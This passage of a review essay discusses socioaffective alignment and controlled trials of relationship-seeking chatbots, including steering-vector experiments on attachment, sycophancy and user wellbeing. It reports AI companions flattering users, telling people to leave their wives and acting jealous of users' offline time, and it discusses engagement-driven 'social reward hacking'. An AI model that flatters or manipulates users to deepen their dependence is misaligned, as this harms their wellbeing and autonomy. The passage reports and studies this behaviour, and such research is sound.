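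In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) use "alignment myopia" to mean training on immediate preferences while neglecting later consequences. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI brought early productivity gains, followed by a gradual loss of expertise. Emotional support can follow the same pattern. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Telling her once that the other person is probably just busy is reasonable, but repeating it over several weeks may stop her from facing the situation honestly. Rating each reply on its own would not catch this.

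Kirk and colleagues suggest "friction by design", meaning small barriers that encourage people to do some things for themselves. They also ask how much weight to give future well-being relative to present well-being, but do not propose an answer.

#### The self and the system

Autonomy is the ability to make choices that are authentically one's own. A personalised assistant could support it by helping a user sort through an overwhelming number of options, but feeling close to the assistant makes her both more open to its advice and easier to sway. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) distinguishes two dangers. In "stealth influence", the user doesn't notice pressure because it looks like care or expertise. In "substitution", she gradually stops forming her own reasons and consulting people who might disagree. Her consent is then poor evidence of autonomy, and telling her that she is talking to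 an AI would not solve the problem.

The framework's central gap is that it offers no test for separating legitimate influence from undue influence. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction remains difficult to draw in practice. The closest they come is to suggest that systems should help users recognise patterns in the relationship that they would not endorse on reflection. This would help a user who had not noticed a pattern, but it would help less if the relationship had already changed the values she uses to judge it.

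Kanwal and Tran try to fill the gap with constraints on how a system may change a person. The person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values should not come into lasting conflict, and she should endorse the whole course of events in retrospect. They state each constraint mathematically, but someone still has to decide how much conflict or regret is acceptable. Requiring her endorsement does not settle the invented example either, since the user may endorse whichever month she had. They also want people's beliefs to stay well grounded and want limits on manipulation. These requirements are more promising, because a user who is happy with flattery can still be left with a false picture of her own work or behaviour.

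Researchers also lack established measures of socioaffective alignment. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) discussed the concept and listed as an open question whether anyone could build informative metrics for it.

#### AI and human bonds

Relatedness is the sense of belonging and connection to others. An AI companion may meet some of this need by easing loneliness while weakening the relationships that would meet it better. Sometimes a companion interferes with those relationships directly. Kirk and colleagues mention chatbots that told people to leave their wives, and *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes companions that act jealous or express distress when a user spends time offline.

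The indirect route is through "frictionless" relationships with AI, which worry Gabriel and colleagues. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) adds that someone used to a frictionless relationship may forget that misunderstanding and repair are a normal part of human relationships. Loneliness often comes before a strong attachment to AI, so Kirk and colleagues fear a cycle in which people turn to an AI companion because they lack human company, and the companion gradually takes the place of other people.

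The effect probably depends on who uses the system and how. Denton and colleagues cite research in which people who already had moderate social networks benefited from AI companions, and note that rehearsing a difficult conversation with an AI can give someone confidence for the real one. A rule that minimised time with companions would lose these benefits.

### Objections and replies

Responses in 2025 and 2026 have mostly built on the paper. Lange cites it as similarly going beyond judging single exchanges, and Anderson and colleagues describe their proposal as complementary to it. The most serious objections concern its assumptions about well-being, influence and the causes of the problem.

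#### Paternalism

If a system is to protect a user's long-term good, someone must decide what that good is. *Positive Alignment* (2026) raises two questions without answering them: when an AI system may resist a person's stated preferences, and whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions have the standing to define flourishing.

The best practical reply is from Anderson and colleagues, who propose an optional mode trained for long-term well-being. The user would choose whether the system acts as a concierge, a collaborator or a coach. Whenever it challenged her, it would give a short reason based on her own stated goals or the evidence, and she could always overrule it. Anderson and colleagues admit that defaults and labels would still steer people. Training on momentary ratings is not neutral either, since it already favours the user's present self over her future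 one.

The people who most need an optional mode may not want it. After a month of flattery, the user in the invented example rates candour at 3 and would probably switch the coach off. She could ask the system in advance to make the coach hard to switch off, but this would raise Alice's problem again.

#### Friends change us too

Friends, teachers and partners all change what people want, and few of us would want to give up their influence. Kanwal and Tran agree that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. Why, then, should an AI's influence be a special problem?

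Lange gives the strongest explanation, that a third party controls the AI companion from outside the relationship. Upbringing and culture shape a friend's character, but nobody can rewrite it overnight. If she becomes dismissive, you can confront her and she has to answer for it. A company can change an AI companion's manner at will and does not have to answer to the user within the relationship.

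This explains why the comparison with friends is misleading, but it doesn't identify which changes in a user are undue. A company could use its control to make a companion more honest, and a friend whom no one controls can be manipulative. Lange defends Kirk and colleagues' concern about AI relationships but thinks that better alignment alone cannot solve the problem, because the provider would keep its power however well the companion behaved.

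Friendship may also be the wrong comparison. A push that is welcome from a coach, for example, might be intrusive from a companion. *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* (Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues, 2025) notes that people expect different things of friends, bosses and teachers, and proposes studies to find out which expectations they extend to AI.

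#### A success of alignment

Suppose a company wants long conversations, a user wants an adoring companion, and the system provides both. It seems odd to call this an alignment failure or reward hacking, since the system is doing what its maker intended.

The objection is right if alignment means only doing what the maker and user want. Kirk and colleagues use a different standard, the user's long-term well-being, and the word "hacking" tends to hide that this is a moral choice. Their best reply is the moving-target argument, on which a user's satisfaction can't be the only evidence that the system serves her well if the system helped to produce that satisfaction. But if she wanted such a companion from the start, understands how it works and would still choose it on reflection, the argument gives no reason to call it misaligned. Calling it misaligned would then require something like an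 objective list theory of well-being.

#### A business that profits from loneliness

Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, describe socioaffective alignment without rejecting it, but they attribute the harm to the business model. Public support for mental health and community life has declined, and companies sell companions to the people left lonely. This creates what they call an "engagement-wellbeing paradox", in which a company can profit by prolonging the loneliness it claims to relieve. They cite an investment firm's estimate that companion apps earn about three cents per hour of use, and that advertising could increase this fivefold. On this account, the training goal is a symptom of the business model, so asking engineers for a better one does not address the cause.

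The two explanations are partly compatible, because a company's incentives affect users through the goals it trains its models to pursue. Kirk and colleagues themselves warn that companies may exploit users' attachment for profit. But the business explanation is incomplete, because Muldoon and Parke set aside general-purpose chatbots on the grounds that their makers face different incentives, yet GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, became sycophantic after OpenAI changed its training signals. A charity that trained a chatbot on the same kind of feedback could develop the same problem.

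Muldoon and Parke's argument about remedies is stronger. A better training goal helps only if a company adopts it, and a company that earns money from every extra hour of use has a reason not to. Anderson and colleagues make a complementary argument about product safeguards. If the underlying model still learns from short-term approval, its training will keep undermining the safeguards, and commercial pressure may weaken them. They do not test this argument, but it suggests that the training would still need to change even if the incentives did.

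## What controlled trials of relationship-seeking AI found

Kirk and colleagues based their theory largely on research about relationships between people. In April 2025, two months after their paper appeared online, Kirk, Summerfield, Vidgen, Hale and three new co-authors began testing how people respond to relationship-seeking AI. Such a model acts as if it wants a bond with the user, for example by showing emotion or talking about itself. The team released the results as a preprint in December 2025. Four of the theory's five authors were testing their own ideas, but they registered their hypotheses and main analyses in advance, which left them less room to pick favourable results.

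In the researchers' survey of UK adults, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. The researchers matched the sample to the population by age, gender and race, but recruited it through an online research platform, whose members may use AI more than most people do. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) describes such use as growing among people who use AI tools.

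### Five versions of one model

To test the effect of a relationship-seeking manner, researchers have to change that manner and as little else as possible. Kirk and colleagues did this with a steering vector, an adjustment to a model's internal activity that turns a trait up or down. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every piece of text as a long list of numbers, *h*. The steering vector *v* is a list of the same length, which the researchers add at one layer:

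$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

The multiplier *λ* sets the strength and direction of the push. To find *v*, the researchers had language models write thousands of test conversations with pairs of alternative replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. An algorithm then adjusted *v* until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made them less likely.

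The researchers applied the vector to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model whose internal activity anyone can alter, at five settings of *λ*. The negative settings (−1 and −0.5) made the model relationship-avoiding, 0 left it unaltered, and the positive settings (0.5 and 1) made it relationship-seeking. The main comparison was between the average of the two relationship-seeking versions and the average of the two relationship-avoiding ones.

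Written instructions to be warm or distant would have been simpler than steering, but users can override them. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, the steered model's relationship-seeking score moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, compared with about four points for models that had only written instructions.

Raising the vector's setting from −1.5 to 1.5 also increased the model's sycophancy on a standard test from 36.9% to 88.6%. The trials used a narrower range, but the relationship-seeking versions were probably still more sycophantic than the others, so the results can't fully separate the effect of seeking a bond from the effect of agreeing with people. Sycophancy may matter a good deal by itself. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues found that after three weeks with a sycophantic AI, people were nearly as likely to seek personal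 advice from it as from close friends and family.

### The two trials

The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, who talked to one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session of 30–40 minutes and answered further questions about a month later. Both studies randomly assigned each person to a version of the model, to conversations about either emotional and personal matters or UK policy, and to a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. Of those who started the four weeks of conversations, 91% completed them, and dropout did not differ noticeably between versions.

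People were not randomly assigned to the month-long or single-session study, so differences between the two groups may reflect differences between the people in them. Differences between versions of the AI within a study are much more likely to be effects of the AI.

### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish "liking" something (finding it pleasant or engaging) from "wanting" it (feeling driven to seek it out or continue). The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes long after they have stopped giving much pleasure. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking participants after each conversation how likeable and engaging the AI was. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress. Each Friday, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over.

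At the start, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the end of the month, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions had risen. Yet people with a relationship-seeking version scored 6.04 points higher on separation distress and 5.83 points higher on wanting to seek AI companionship in future.

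These differences are modest on a 100-point scale. The DeepMind report defines emotional dependence as finding it hard to part with a system, which is a much stronger reaction than being slightly sadder on a Friday. The differences are also based on self-reports, and people may not know how much they would miss a chatbot until it is gone.

The researchers tried to avoid this problem by watching what people did. At the end, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to their AI or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so participants who said goodbye spent extra time without earning more. Overall, 44% said goodbye, and people who had used the AI for a month were about twice as likely to do so as people who had used it once.

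On this measure, however, the relationship-seeking versions did not differ significantly from the relationship-avoiding ones on average. Many users of the most distant version also said goodbye, and 15.8% of those who did felt worse about the AI afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% of those who said goodbye to the other versions. Some users may have said goodbye out of politeness rather than attachment. The clearest evidence that a relationship-seeking manner increases wanting therefore comes from what people said about their feelings.

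### The strongest pull came from the middle of the range

The moderately relationship-seeking AI, with *λ* at 0.5, was the most engaging, produced the most attachment and left people with the greatest wish for AI companionship. At the maximum setting, people liked the AI less and became less attached to it. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at a robot that looks almost human. Excessive displays of emotion, or claims to have lived a human life, may put people off in a similar way.

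This matters because commercial models seem to be near the middle of the range. The researchers gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had another model score the replies for relationship-seeking. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale, and recent models scored, on average, about the same as the steered Llama at a *λ* of 0.3. A developer could make users more attached to a chatbot without making it seem strange, and a rule aimed only at extreme displays of affection would not cover the versions that attract users most strongly.

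The comparison is approximate because it uses an automated score of single replies. Llama-3.1-70B was also much smaller than the leading models of 2025. A more capable model might hold people's interest for longer, so the fall in engagingness may not occur with current chatbots.

### One extra case in every 23 people

Kirk and colleagues estimated how each participant's liking and wanting changed over the month, because an average can't show whether the two moved in different directions within the same person. Both rose for 45.2% of people, and both fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked the AI more without wanting it more. The remaining 23.0% wanted it more while liking it less, a pattern the researchers treat as a signal of dependency.

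Relationship-seeking AI made this pattern more common. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, the researchers would expect one extra person to show it. That is a difference of about four percentage points, or roughly 25% of people against 21%. They would also expect one extra person for every 23 who had emotional conversations instead of political ones, and one for every 11 who had both a relationship-seeking AI and emotional conversations instead of neither.

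About a fifth of the people who talked to a deliberately distant AI also showed the pattern, so a relationship-seeking manner can't be its main cause. The classification also depends on the direction of each trend rather than its size, so someone whose enthusiasm fell and Friday sadness rose only slightly would be counted alongside someone in real difficulty.

A 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, applied stricter definitions to 12 studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that the studies did not establish either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Attachment in the psychological sense has four parts, according to Dolan (2026) in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*: wanting to stay close to someone, turning to them in distress, using them as a secure base from which to explore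 the world, and being upset by separation. Problematic use means losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out other priorities or continuing despite real harm. Using a chatbot for comfort does not by itself imply either one.

That conclusion reflects a lack of proof and does not rule out that some people are addicted. The review was not exhaustive, and its selection of studies had to be reconstructed because the original search records had not survived. But its definitions are a useful check on the Kirk trials. Separation distress is only one of the four parts of attachment, and the dependency pattern includes no measure of lost control or harm. Other researchers use looser standards. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, a review of research on problematic AI use, describes work that treats feeling "incomplete" without access to AI as a sign of emotional attachment.

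### Well-being and beliefs about AI

Kirk and colleagues found that using a relationship-seeking AI for a month had no discernible effect on people's emotional or social health. If the AI met a real need, people should have ended up feeling better. The researchers measured emotional and social health with two scores that combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a plausible range of only 0.05 standard deviations worse to 0.05 better. People did feel slightly more cheerful straight after talking to a relationship-seeking version, but this benefit shrank over the weeks.

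The topic of conversation also mattered, for some outcomes as much as the AI's manner. The differences below are in points on 0–100 scales, except for emotional health, which is in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding AI | Emotional compared with political conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Wish for future AI companionship | +5.83 | +7.50 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.48 | +5.72 |
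| How conscious AI seems | +11.01 | +5.42 |
| Emotional health | No discernible effect | −0.06 |

After a month, people who talked about their feelings wanted more AI companionship than people who talked about policy, but had marginally worse emotional health. Their emotional health was about the same as the single-session group's, while the political group's was slightly better, so the difference doesn't show that emotional conversations harmed them. Kirk and colleagues suggest that these conversations may have taken time away from something more beneficial, but this rests on comparing two groups to which people weren't randomly assigned.

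The effects on belief are among the largest in the trials. Most participants continued to think that AI is not really conscious, but a month with a relationship-seeking version raised belief in AI consciousness by 4.93 points. A single session had no such effect a month later. Companies that change a chatbot's manner may therefore also affect users' beliefs about what chatbots are.

The finding on well-being has two limits. The participants came from the general population, and an average close to zero could hide serious harm to a few vulnerable people. Everyone in the month-long trial talked to an AI, so comparing the versions can't detect an effect they all shared.

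### What the trials mean for the theory

Developers usually collect preferences from single interactions, which is when relationship-seeking AI is most appealing. A company that chose among the five versions by first-session ratings would have overestimated how much people would keep enjoying the relationship-seeking ones. Kirk and colleagues' theory predicts this, and it is the trials' strongest support for the claim that the usual feedback can give a chatbot the wrong goal.

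However, later ratings would have corrected much of that error, because participants gradually warmed to the more distant versions. The moving-target argument is about a harder problem, a system that changes what its user wants. The increased wish for AI companionship is better evidence of that, because participants were randomly assigned a version and the version affected what they wanted a month later.

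The trials provide less evidence about social reward hacking. Nobody trained the model on the participants' reactions, so the trials could not show a system learning to exploit them. Social reward hacking also involves harm to long-term well-being, and relationship-seeking AI caused no measurable loss of well-being in a month. The results fit a milder description, in which people come to want something that does them little good.

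Kirk and colleagues had expected relationships with AI to deepen as systems became more personalised, but the results for memory supported this theory least. Participants noticed the memory, rating the AI's recall of earlier conversations at 83.6 on a 100-point scale with memory and 33.0 without it. But most of memory's effects were null, and the rest were small, such as a shift of 2.98 points towards seeing the AI as a friend.

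The researchers' explanation is that a relationship-seeking manner creates an illusion of personalisation. Even among people whose AI had no memory, the relationship-seeking versions seemed 13.2 points more personalised than the others. The memory in the trial was also limited to written summaries of short conversations. Memory might have a stronger effect in an assistant that has handled someone's correspondence for two years. The evidence so far still suggests that a chatbot's manner matters more than what it remembers.

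### Evidence from other studies

A similar trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found fewer effects. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four, but their problems may have led to the heavy use rather than resulted from it.

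The two trials don't flatly contradict each other. Fang and colleagues tested an engaging voice rather than a model that acts as if it wants a bond, and with about half as many participants, they were less likely to detect small effects. But personal conversations did not significantly increase emotional dependence in their trial, which is evidence against the finding that emotional conversations increase attachment. In both trials, a month of assigned conversations made little difference to how lonely people were.

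Surveys of people who already use companions give more worrying results. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, studied 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service offering chatbots with invented personalities. Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using the service, but 51.0% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Those who used it mainly for companionship had lower well-being, especially if they used it intensively or told it a lot about themselves. Overall, though, more intensive use was associated with higher well-being, so time spent with a chatbot is a poor guide to whether it is harming the user.

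Diyi Yang, the survey's senior author, said that in many cases "people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI" (Stanford University, 2026). But the survey can't show that chatbots caused the loneliness, because it measured everyone's well-being only once, and people with smaller social networks were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots in the first place. A year-long study of adults in four English-speaking countries is more informative because it could track the order of events. It found that loneliness may lead people to chatbots for company, and that this use may then make them lonelier, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026). Kirk and colleagues feared this cycle, but without random assignment, something else in people's lives could have driven both changes.

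A trial in which some people stop using AI can detect effects that a comparison between chatbots would miss. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became slightly less lonely (by 0.10 standard deviations) and saw more people in person. Their emotional state and wider psychological well-being did not change significantly. Participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected their answers, and more people dropped out of the one-day group than the two-week group.

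Most of these people used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and 20.2% said they had never used AI socially. The reduction in loneliness was greater for people who had held an account for longer, but not for those who had used ChatGPT for more hours a day. Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of using an AI. If Zhao and colleagues are right that AI assistants displace such exchanges, even a chatbot that shows no warmth could make its users a little lonelier by answering questions they would otherwise have asked other people.
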